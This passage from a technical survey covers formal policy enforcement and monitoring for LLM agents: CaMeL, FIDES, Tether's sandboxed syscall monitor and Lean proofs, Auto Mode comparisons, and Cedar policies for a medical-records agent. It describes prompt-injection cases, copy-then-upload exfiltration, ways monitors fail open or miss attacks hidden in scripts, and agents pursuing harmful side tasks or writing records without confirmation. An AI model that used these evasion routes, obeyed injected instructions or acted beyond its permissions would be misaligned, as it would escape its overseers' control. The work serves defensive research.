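Dongol's computer-checked proofs establish a guarantee that benchmarks cannot provide. It applies to agents that, like CaMeL, fix their plan before reading untrusted text. Suppose that, as soon as the agent first reads such text, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. An injection then cannot reveal anything that the attacker could not have learned from the plan's normal operation. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call.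 It does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as AgentDojo's ordinary agent.

CaMeL had no comparable proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found leaks in its tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not mark `rich` as secret, although its value reveals that the balance is not low. The program can then leak this by sending an email if `rich` is true.

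Garby and colleagues built a replacement language in which every value carries a label, and proved its security properties in Lean. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Turning on those checks halved CaMeL's utility.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it runs. If a plan disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeLoT rejects it and sends the planning model an example of the violation so the model can repair the plan. Checking in advance also lets CaMeLoT verify that every ticket the plan opens is eventually closed, a kind of rule that a runtime monitor cannot enforce. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it allows for each loop repeating any number of times.

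Fixing a plan in advance does not suit every task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, notes that in some tasks the planner cannot choose the next step without seeing untrusted content. In Chrome, Google lets the planning model read web pages and adds a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, to check proposed actions. According to Google Cloud, this second model receives only a description of the action and can block it.

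Microsoft announced in May 2026 that it had added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). In the announcement's example, an agent reads a public bug report on GitHub that contains an instruction to post the contents of a private file. The framework lets the agent open the file, but then labels the conversation private and blocks the public comment. An operator can choose to have a person review such calls instead of blocking them.

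Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, and in GitHub's MCP server, which now labels the data it returns. A prototype Rego policy for Teams messages allows a message if no untrusted data has influenced the call, or if everyone in the channel may already read the content. Otherwise, it refers the message to the user.

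These products still depend on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the Agent Framework treats the tool's data as trusted and public, so a missing label fails open, as it does under FORGE's leak rule. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private bug report, any instruction hidden in that email would also be labeled trusted.

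## Tether: rules about what a shell command actually does

Rules in Cedar, Dogwood and FORGE rely on a tool call's name and arguments to describe what the tool will do. That works for a refund tool, which pays the amount in its `amount` field. But coding agents often work through one general tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and its only argument is the text of the command.

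*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a command's text can reveal. A user asks an agent to remove the files left over from the last build and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` looks up the meaning of `clean` in a project file called the Makefile. In one project, `clean` deletes a folder that the compiler can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and its whole version history. A rule that checks only the command has to treat both cases the same way. Also checking the Makefile would help here, but a Makefile can call a script, which can call a compiled program that is hard to read.

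Running the command would reveal its effects, but it might also delete the source code. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system, developed largely at Google DeepMind, that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and then decides whether to keep the result.

### Running the command before deciding

When an agent proposes a command, Tether takes these steps:

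1. It places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files through the layer, but everything it writes, changes or deletes stays in the layer.
2. It runs the command and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.
3. It translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including `read`, `copy`, `delete` and `uploadNet`.
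4. It checks these actions against the policy.
5. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the layer's changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

The temporary layer follows the design of `try`, a tool for inspecting a command's effects before accepting them (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*). It uses a Linux feature that presents two folders as one. Changed files in the upper folder hide the originals in the lower one, and a deletion leaves a marker in the upper folder. The tool does not copy the whole disk first, so it is fairly fast. Five scripts written by ChatGPT took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long with `try` as without it. Lamprou and colleagues designed the tool for mistakes and accidents, and did not try to cover programs that deliberately escape it. Tether assumes a hostile agent, so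 it needs a stronger sandbox than `try` was meant to provide.

Tether can discard a command's file changes, but it cannot take back a network request that has left the machine. It therefore sends all outgoing requests through a proxy on the same machine. The proxy holds each request while the monitor checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it. If a command does something forbidden after a permitted request has gone out, Tether can undo only the file changes.

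### Upload, copy, upload

In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, a company's inventory is in the file `servers.csv`. An agent may work with this file locally and may upload status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. Tether gives every file a confidentiality label. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the status report, `report.txt`, starts as Public. With the names changed, a simplified rule for uploads is:

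```
rule no_leaks : on uploadNet(file, host)
  if σ[file, content] ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny
```

Here σ is the map from files to labels, and ⊑ means "is no stricter than". The agent proposes three commands:

| Step | Command | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` before | Decision | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload `report.txt` | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Public | allow | Public |
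| 2 | copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)` | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | upload `report.txt` | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical. Step 2 is harmless in itself, since the inventory stays on the machine, and no rule in the example restricts copying. But it changes the report's label, so the rule gives a different result in step 3.

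If the agent had first passed the inventory through several temporary files, each copy would have kept the Sensitive label and the same rule would have blocked the upload. Dogwood logs events but doesn't label files, so it needs a separate rule for each number of intermediate copies. Tether still lets the agent copy a public template and upload the copy, because the copy is also labeled Public.

### The state and how it changes

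Tether's monitor keeps a state with three parts, S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

- T, the context taint, is the label of everything the agent has read into its conversation so far.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator.
- σ gives the label of each file and network address. It also labels attributes such as a file's size and location.

The confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Write ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. Two of the rules for updating the state are then:

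`read(r)`: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)

`copy(s, d)`: σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

The term loc(d) is the label of the folder that contains the destination file. In step 2 of the example, the folder is Public, so the report's new label is Sensitive ⊔ Public, which is Sensitive.

Copying a file leaves T unchanged because the contents go from disk to disk without reaching the language model. If the agent prints the inventory to the screen, the text enters its conversation and T becomes Sensitive. From then on, any file the agent writes from its conversation becomes at least Sensitive, since the model may be repeating what it read. This makes Tether more precise than a monitor that assumes the agent has read every file a command touches. FORGE's provenance graph does not follow data from file to file inside a command.

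T can only rise, because none of the 11 actions lowers it. The simplified rule checks only the file's label, but the fuller version checks T ⊔ σ(file), so an agent that prints the inventory for a local check cannot upload even the harmless status report to GitHub afterwards. Sistla and colleagues point out that they could add an action for lowering labels, as older information-flow systems have, but their policy did not need one.

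Each label also has an integrity part, Trusted or Untrusted, which Tether tracks in the same way. The policy in the trials lets an agent gain administrator rights (P) only if everything it has read is Trusted and no stricter than Internal, so a hostile web page labelled Untrusted cannot cause the agent to run a command as administrator.

### How policies combine

Within a single policy, deny rules override allow rules, and a default decision applies to actions that no rule matches. A policy can also refer to other policies through `require` or `grant`. With `require`, the combined policy allows an action only if every required policy allows it too. `grant` can change a default "deny" to "allow" for an action that no local rule matches, but it cannot override a matching local rule or a required policy that denies the action.

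The policy in the trials requires four smaller policies, which cover secrets, system files, network traffic and administrator rights. Together they contain 24 rules. A company could assign each smaller policy to a different team, and no team could cancel another's prohibition by adding a permission to its own policy.

All four parts allow whatever they do not forbid, whereas Cedar denies by default. Denying by default would be hard to use here, since even a command that lists a folder's contents can touch hundreds of files. But allowing by default means that a forgotten label fails open, as in FORGE, because an unlabeled file counts as Public and Trusted.

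### What the developers proved in Lean

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside Lean, so their prototype's monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. Unlike Cedar, the prototype has no separate engine to test against a proven model.

Some of the proofs apply to every policy in the language. Adding a permissive rule cannot reverse a denial by an existing rule, nothing can bypass a required policy, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A denied action also leaves the state unchanged, so an agent cannot alter labels through failed attempts.

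Other proofs concern the particular policy from the trials. They establish seven invariants, statements that remain true after any sequence of permitted actions, however long. Two of them are:

- **No secret access.** If the agent starts with no Secret data in its conversation, data labelled Secret never enters it.
- **No exfiltration.** Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services, such as its database.

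Induction can prove claims about action sequences of any length, such as the claim that T never becomes Secret. We assume that T is not Secret at the start. Suppose it is still not Secret after some number of actions. Only `read` and `recvNet`, which brings a network response into the conversation, can change T, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. If the next action is a permitted `read` or `recvNet`, it combines T with a label no stricter than Sensitive, so the result is also no stricter than Sensitive.

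The full invariant is harder to prove because it concerns the data itself. Suppose a command copies a Secret file to a new file with an ordinary name. If the copy didn't also get the Secret label, the agent could read it while T stayed low, and the argument about T would still hold. The proof must therefore also show that data keeps its label through every permitted action. A language model drafted the proofs and Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. When a proof fails, the model can instead look for a counterexample, a specific sequence of permitted actions that breaks the invariant.

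The proofs need induction because Tether's state, unlike ActGov's finite summary, has a label for every file, and the number of files is unlimited.

The proofs take the labels as given. Linux stores password hashes in `/etc/shadow`, which the published default labels mark as Internal. An operator can extend these labels for each environment. The policy lets Internal data go to any host not on a blocklist, and the default blocklist is empty. The policy satisfies the no-exfiltration invariant, but the invariant covers only Secret and Sensitive data, so the policy would not stop an agent with permission to read the password hashes from sending them out.

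### From system calls to abstract actions

The Lean proofs start from a list of abstract actions. A separate program, Isolate, produces that list from the recorded system calls, and nobody has proved that it does so correctly. If Isolate missed the copy in step 2 of the example, the report would keep its Public label, and the monitor, though working correctly, would apply a proven policy to a false label.

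System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the written text came from the first file. Like FORGE, Isolate assumes the worst. For each running program, it keeps a set of the files that the program has read, including those that reached it through other programs. It then interprets the program's output as follows:

| What the program does | Files read before | Abstract action |
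|---|---|---|
| writes to a file | none | `write` |
| writes to a file | one | `copy` |
| writes to a file | several | `concatenate` |
| prints to the screen | one or more | a `read` of each file |
| sends data over the network | one or more | an `uploadNet` of each file |

A script that reads the inventory and then writes only today's date to a log therefore makes the log Sensitive.

To test Isolate, the developers wrote a program that generates random sequences of file operations and computes the correct labels in advance. It carries out each operation using a randomly chosen method, such as a copy command or a pipeline that passes text between programs, then compares the monitor's decision and final labels with the correct ones. The developers also had an agent try to evade the monitor and fixed the faults this exposed. They found no successful evasion of the final version.

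Tether has to trust the software beneath Isolate, which includes the Linux kernel, the tracing software, the file-system layer and the network proxy. The kernel alone is far larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to verify. Tether's policy engine is nearly small enough to verify, but the software that supplies its facts is much too large.

The tracing is also slow enough that it held up the experiments. Tether uses strace, a standard Linux tool, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. *ActPlane* (2026), which also enforces policies on agents from within the operating system, uses eBPF and adds 1.9% to 8.4% to total running time. It doesn't do the same work as Tether, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast Tether could become.

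### The comparison with Auto Mode

Many developers already use a language model to check commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a classifier, rather than the user, would approve the agent's actions in new sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the tools' results, which might contain injected instructions. It is instructed to judge the real effect of a command, including the effect of any script the agent wrote earlier in the session. But it does not observe that effect, and it can't see the contents of a script that was already in the project.

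Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in copies of production systems. The agent did only its assigned task in the legitimate runs, but also pursued a harmful side task in the attacks. The researchers tested Auto Mode with its default rules, then again after adding Tether's policy and the lists for each task to its instructions.

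| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Giving Auto Mode the policy reduced false positives but let a few more attacks through, because the model sometimes allowed requests to hosts that were not on the list. Neither version caught attacks hidden inside scripts. Auto Mode could also reach different verdicts when the researchers retested the same run.

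The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode's default rules blocked 35.3% of legitimate runs, while Tether blocked 2.3%. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of legitimate runs, while Tether missed no attacks and blocked 5.0% of legitimate runs. An operator whose work resembles LinuxArena's could reasonably choose either.

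Anthropic reports a much lower false-positive rate for Auto Mode, 0.4% of individual tool calls. When false positives are counted by run, a single false block is enough to count the whole run. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, about 9.5% of runs with 25 calls would contain at least one, so the two figures may be closer than they look. On a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, Auto Mode missed 17%.

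In 57 of its 74 false positives, Tether correctly identified what the agent had done. In 50 of these, the agent edited a protected system file that its task had not mentioned, for example while installing software. In the other seven, it contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct under the policy, and a cautious company might agree. The remaining 17 false positives came from commands such as a text search of the entire disk, which opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether treats the agent as having read them all. System calls alone cannot show whether it did, so better engineering of the same method would not remove this error.

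### What the trials left out

The 100% figure applies only to runs that Tether can follow. The researchers kept runs in which every action ran in the foreground and corresponded to an abstract action. They excluded runs that used databases or background programs, and runs they could not reproduce.

A stricter policy that forbids all background programs and database connections would intercept many of the excluded runs, another 36.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. But it would also interfere with ordinary work, since developers routinely start a server in the background to test it. Sistla and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this policy.

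Rules about effects would not help with the runs that require a judgement about content (28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena). For example, an agent might add a malicious line to a source file that it has permission to edit. The edit would break no rule about the file, the action or the labels, because the harm lies in what the code means. Schneider's limit also applies, so Tether cannot rule out leaks through an agent's choices, which no single run can reveal.

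The trials also replayed recorded commands. A real attacker whose first attempt failed would try another, which the recordings cannot capture. A real agent on a legitimate task might find an acceptable route when blocked, or might give up, so the trials do not measure how much work agents would complete under Tether.

The researchers developed the policy by having a language model propose rules, testing them on benchmark runs, and having the model revise them until the policy satisfied the invariants without blocking too much legitimate work. The 4.7% is therefore probably lower than the rate a company would see on new tasks. The researchers also set labels and lists of permitted hosts from each task's description, without using information about the attacks. A company would have to set these labels and lists for its own tasks. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community took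 about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, is one way to handle questions of content. It also runs each command in a sandbox first, but then has a language model judge from a report of the effects whether they fit the user's request. In one test, a harmless-looking command called a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. When Wu and colleagues gave the model predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false blocks did not. This supports Tether's premise that a monitor should observe what a command does, but Caper relies on a model's decisions and has no equivalent of Tether's proofs. On a second benchmark, harm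 occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 runs

More than one in six of the runs in the comparison were attacks. In ordinary use attacks are rare, and this changes what a block means. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 10 are attacks, and Tether performs as it did in the trials. It blocks all 10 attacks. It also blocks 4.7% of the other 99,990 runs, which is about 4,700. The probability that a blocked run is an attack follows from Bayes' theorem:

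P(attack | block) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.047) ≈ 0.002

Only about one blocked run in 470 is an attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Given two intrusions a day among a million log records, even a detector that missed nothing would have to limit false alarms to one record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

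In the example, Tether's false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.7% to 0.01% for half of its blocks to stop real attacks. If only the 17 runs with unintended reads count as errors, the rate is 1.1%, which still means about 1,070 false blocks. Auto Mode with Tether's policy would make about 3,500 false blocks and miss roughly one of the 10 attacks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage one attack could do.

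Whether 4,700 false blocks are tolerable also depends on what happens after a block. They may be if the agent receives the reason and finds another way, since each might then delay it by only a few seconds. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could instead refer some denials to the user. People would then have to pick out 10 attacks among some 4,700 requests. Anthropic tested how well people do this by showing each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it, and among those who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% did. If a company's staff did no better, they would stop one or two of the 10 attacks that Tether had caught.

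## A medical-records agent: turning a written policy into code

The systems described so far start from rules already written in a formal language. Most organisations keep their rules in prose, so a person or a language model has to translate them. Two research teams translated the same 88-rule policy for an agent that handles patient records, one by writing the code by hand and the other by using language models.

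### The policy and the hand-coded checks

The agent comes from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks in an electronic medical record system, such as looking up a patient's records or ordering a medication. It has no safety policy, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had language models write one for *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which identifies ways a system could cause harm, then produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and the researchers sampled and condensed these into 38 more rules. No clinician reviewed the policy, so it may differ from what a hospital would require.

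In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, Hong, She and colleagues put 31 of the 88 rules out of scope, such as those about how the system stores data. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the other 57. The rest, such as a rule that the assistant stay neutral and avoid offering medical opinions, need judgement. The researchers hand-coded 23 of the 34. The benchmark's software already enforced one more, and the last ten needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

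They then ran GPT-5 with three sets of tools, always with the full policy in its prompt:

- **Raw:** two general tools, GET for reading from the record system and POST for writing to it.
- **Baseline:** eight specific tools, such as one for ordering a medication.
- **Guardrail:** the same eight tools with the hand-coded checks added.

Another language model played the user. Besides the 300 ordinary tasks, there were 50 adversarial ones, in which the user tried to make the agent break a rule.

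On ordinary tasks, 39.0% of Raw runs and 23.0% of Baseline runs broke at least one hand-coded rule. On adversarial tasks the figures were 78.0% and 62.0%. The Guardrail figure is zero because the same checks that define a violation also block it. With the checks, the agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59% in Baseline and 64% in Raw, so the checks did not reduce task completion on this benchmark.

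### One clause from prose to Cedar

Hand-coding 23 rules is manageable, but a large organisation may have thousands. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system from the security company Sondera that drafts the rules automatically:

1. Ordinary software generates a Cedar schema from the tool descriptions.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the policy, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the schema, and drafts rules in Cedar.
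3. A deterministic critic runs Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, rules that have no effect, and contradictions. It returns any errors to Gemini for up to three more attempts.
4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the prose.

One clause of the policy covers every write to a patient's record. The agent must first restate which patient it means, giving at least the name together with the date of birth, the medical record number or both. The user must then explicitly confirm. In condensed form, the Cedar rule is:

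```cedar
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"PreToolUse",
    resource
) when {
    ["post_observation", "post_service_request",
     "post_medication_request", "post_request"].contains(context.tool) &&
    context has session &&
    !context.session.pending_write_confirmed
};
```

`PreToolUse` marks a call that has not yet run, and the four tools are the ones that write to the record. The last line checks the flag `pending_write_confirmed`. Cedar cannot read a conversation, so other software reads it first and sets the flag to true or false. According to the comments in the code, the flag is true if the agent has restated the record number and the date of birth and the user has confirmed in their latest turn.

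This is stricter than the clause, which also accepts a name and date of birth without the record number. The deterministic critic cannot find the discrepancy because it checks the Cedar rules but not the software that sets the flag, and ActGov has the same gap.

The finished set has 39 prohibitions and a default rule that allows everything else. According to the notes on each rule, 19 prohibitions come from the written policy and the other 20 from Hong and colleagues' own code, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed into Cedar so that the two systems could be compared. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, but they don't count how many of the 88 they cover. The 19 prohibitions draw on 17 clauses of a policy file that has 56 according to the code comments, so that count can't be compared directly with 23 rules out of 88.

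### What the replay measured

Mondl and colleagues did not run an agent under their rules. They replayed recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' three conditions through the Cedar engine and counted the runs it would have blocked:

| Tasks | Tools | Runs that broke a hand-coded rule | Runs Cedar blocked | Runs with a write that Cedar blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
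| Ordinary | Baseline | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Guardrail | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Baseline | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Guardrail | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

Cedar's block rate is lower than the earlier violation rate in both Raw rows, although Mondl and colleagues write that it is consistently higher because their rules cover more of the policy. The shortfall comes from runs that only read data. On ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 2 of the 211 such runs in Raw, compared with 94 of 216 in Baseline. This is probably because several rules about lookups name specific tools, such as `get_observation`, and the Raw agents used the general GET tool instead.

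The Baseline figure also contradicts the paper's statement that Cedar cannot block a run without a write. Cedar blocked about two in five of the ordinary runs in which the agent only looked something up, in Baseline and Guardrail combined.

Cedar blocked all 99 adversarial runs that contained a write. Open Source For You's *Sondera Open Sources AI Agent Policy Enforcement Harness* reported these as 99 blocked "adversarial unsafe write attempts", but Mondl and colleagues did not establish that each write was unsafe. The same rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs with a write, or 98%, so they barely distinguished attacks from routine orders. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked every run in both groups. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under their rules, although they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection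 off.

### Could the recorded runs have passed?

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, were the rule above and one that implements a separate clause forbidding writing without confirmation. Their counts match because both test the same flag. How far the block rate is evidence about safety therefore depends largely on whether the recorded agents could have made that flag true.

In principle, the agents could have obtained confirmation, because the simulated user knew the patient's details and could answer a request for it. Six ordinary runs with a write passed, five in Baseline and one in Guardrail. The policy in the prompt also told the agents to confirm. Many of the blocked runs may therefore be real violations, in which an agent changed a record without asking.

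That explanation fits the Guardrail runs poorly. According to the comments in Mondl and colleagues' code, Hong and colleagues' server let a write through only after the agent had presented the patient's details and the user had replied "CONFIRM". Yet Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary Guardrail runs with a write. There are several possible reasons:

- The recordings may include attempts that the server had already refused. Cedar would block such a run even if the agent then obtained confirmation and tried again.
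- Hong and colleagues built user confirmation into the agent's own code, so it may not appear in the recording as an ordinary turn of conversation.
- The agent may have restated the name and date of birth, which satisfies the clause but not the flag.
- Another of the 39 rules may have blocked the run.

Mondl and colleagues do not separate these cases. Someone could do so by reading a sample of the blocked runs to check whether the user had confirmed.

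As in Tether's trials, a replay cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal. Hong and colleagues think that retrying after a refusal may explain why their agents completed more tasks with the checks than without them.

### Coverage and faithfulness

FORGE, the provenance system described earlier, can also use a language model to translate prose into its rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that this translation has no formal guarantee, since the model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. It therefore proposes checking the rules for coverage and faithfulness before deployment. Coverage means that each relevant requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule representing it, and faithfulness means that the prose justifies each formal rule.

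For example, FORGE's rule against leaks has the same three conditions as the English sentence it translates, so a reviewer can match them one by one. If the translation had dropped the condition about untrusted text, the requirement would still have a rule, but that rule would block every external message containing sensitive data. The faithfulness check should catch this error.

The medical policy is harder. Four of its eight sections have no Cedar rules, because they concern how the agent talks and reasons. Mondl and colleagues list these omissions openly, so a reader can see where coverage ends. Several of the rules that do exist have problems of faithfulness:

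- **Urgency.** The policy forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for that. A rule copied from Hong and colleagues' code forbids any stated priority *except* "stat", the medical term for "immediately". Together the two rules block every non-urgent order that states a priority. The copied rule fired 280 times.
- **Minimum data.** The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at once. The number 50 appears nowhere in the policy, and the rule fired 139 times.
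- **Tool errors.** The policy tells the agent to stop and report when a tool fails. The Cedar rule blocks every call, including lookups, as long as the latest tool result was an error. If a refusal counts as an error, an agent could not correct a rejected order and try again.
- **Purpose.** The policy allows the use of patient data only for patient care. The Cedar rule tests whether an argument called `purpose` contains "patient care", as the hand-coded check also does. The model writes that argument, so an agent gathering records for an employer could pass by writing the approved phrase.

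The urgency rules also show a limit of automatic checks for contradictions. Mondl and colleagues' critic checks for sets of rules that no request can satisfy. An order that leaves the priority blank satisfies both urgency rules, as does an urgent order that the user asked for, so the set is not contradictory, but it is still wrong for a clinic that marks its routine orders "routine".

A careful reviewer could find these problems by comparing each rule with its clause, and the source notes make that easier. But FORGE does not report how often its two checks catch errors. It also requires the policy to be fixed before the agent runs. If a model wrote a new policy for each task, each policy would need its own review.

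### AutoCedar: what the policy must allow and must deny

Reviewing finished rules depends on someone noticing what is wrong with them. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) instead has a reviewer approve small statements of intent before any policy exists. A solver then checks the finished policy against those statements for every possible request.

In their main example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download one that is under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release, and the app denies everything else. AutoCedar handles this in five steps:

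1. A language model proposes the vocabulary in small pieces, such as "each album has a band". A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it affects. If the document does not state whether its list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
3. The model writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar. The reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence.
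4. Ordinary software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor describes requests that the final policy must allow. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow, so the policy must deny everything outside it.
5. The model writes the policy, and the solver tests it against the floors and ceilings. If a test fails, the model tries again, up to 20 attempts by default.

For downloads, write *b* for "the user belongs to this album's band", *p* for "the user is the producer" and *e* for "the track is under embargo". The floors and ceiling are:

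Floor for the band: *b* ∧ ¬*e*

Floor for the producer: *p* ∧ ¬*e*

Ceiling: (*b* ∧ ¬*e*) ∨ (*p* ∧ ¬*e*)

Let L be the set of requests that at least one floor covers, U the set that the ceiling permits, and P the set that the policy allows. The policy passes if:

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The document denies everything it does not mention, so L and U are equal and the policy has to match them exactly. If a document left some requests undecided, they would lie between L and U, and the policy could allow or deny them.

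To show a failure, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver found that the policy now allowed a request the ceiling did not, for the producer to download an embargoed track. AutoCedar sent the model this example and told it to tighten the policy. When a policy fails a floor, AutoCedar tells the model to loosen the policy instead. The model cannot change the floors or ceilings to make its policy pass.

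Floors would help with the medical rules, which were tested mainly for what they block. A clinic could write a floor requiring the policy to allow a confirmed order marked "routine". The solver would then find that the urgency rules deny such an order.

Amazon's AgentCore can also draft Cedar rules from a description in English. According to Vatsa and colleagues, AgentCore and Sondera's system both check the drafts for general faults, such as invalid or conflicting rules, but do not compare them with a reviewed statement of each requirement.

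### How often AutoCedar was right

Vatsa and colleagues first tested whether a model can satisfy floors and ceilings supplied by someone else. On 221 tasks, AutoCedar produced a passing policy every time with both GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, averaging under three attempts and five cents per task. AutoCedar's feedback contributed to this success rate. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 85 times with one attempt and only the prose and schema, 94 times when it could retry with the solver's plain output, and all 100 times with the full feedback.

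For a harder test, the researchers measured how often AutoCedar derives the right floors and ceilings from prose. They built 200 cases, each with a correct policy that AutoCedar was not given, and used the solver to check whether AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests. It did in 178 cases (89%). GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used, matched the correct policy in 132 (66%) when it wrote the policy directly.

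Three of AutoCedar's other 22 runs did not finish. In the remaining 19, the policy passed every solver check but was wrong because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of these, the floors required the policy to allow something the correct policy denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error in access control.

AutoCedar also had to build the vocabulary when it worked from requirements documents written for real software projects. One set describes iTrust, a healthcare system. The researchers derived 208 access requests from it and took the expected decisions from another team's annotations. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 181 of the requests, and its policy decided 179 correctly. Direct generation could express 189 but decided only 51 correctly, because its broad categories lost distinctions that the decisions depended on.

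The 200 cases probably make the task look easier than it is. A language model wrote their prose from exact specifications, so that prose is more explicit than most organisations' documents. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the version in which people do the reviewing. A hurried employee might approve a plausible but wrong condition, while someone who knows the organisation might catch errors that a model would miss.

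### What a solver can settle and what a person has to

For the medical agent, a solver could prove that no write goes through while `pending_write_confirmed` is false, or that the rules stay within a set of floors and ceilings. It cannot prove that the flag is true only when a user has really confirmed. That depends on the software that reads the conversation, which has to be tested on conversations that people have labelled. A solver also cannot check whether the vocabulary correctly describes the real situation. In the album example, a model could have given each user a role called "band member", which would let members of any band download the tracks. Every later check would use that vocabulary, so none would find the mistake.

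Other gaps need someone who knows the work. A clinician can decide whether 50 records is a sensible limit for a patient with a long illness, or supply the dosage units that Hong and colleagues had to leave out. Clinical staff do not have to read Cedar to help. The solver can turn a disagreement between two versions of a rule into a specific request, such as a confirmed blood test marked "routine", and a nurse can say whether the agent should be able to order it. But if nobody wrote a requirement down, the solver has nothing to compare the policy with, so nobody will ask the nurse about it.

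## Airline and retail agents: what enforcement does to task success

Testing whether blocking prevents useful work requires running live agents under the rules, rather than replaying recorded runs as the medical-records trial did. Several teams have done this on two customer-service benchmarks. Blocking usually raised success on airline tasks and made little difference on retail ones. The same kind of check stopped one office assistant from doing most of its useful work.

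### How the benchmarks work

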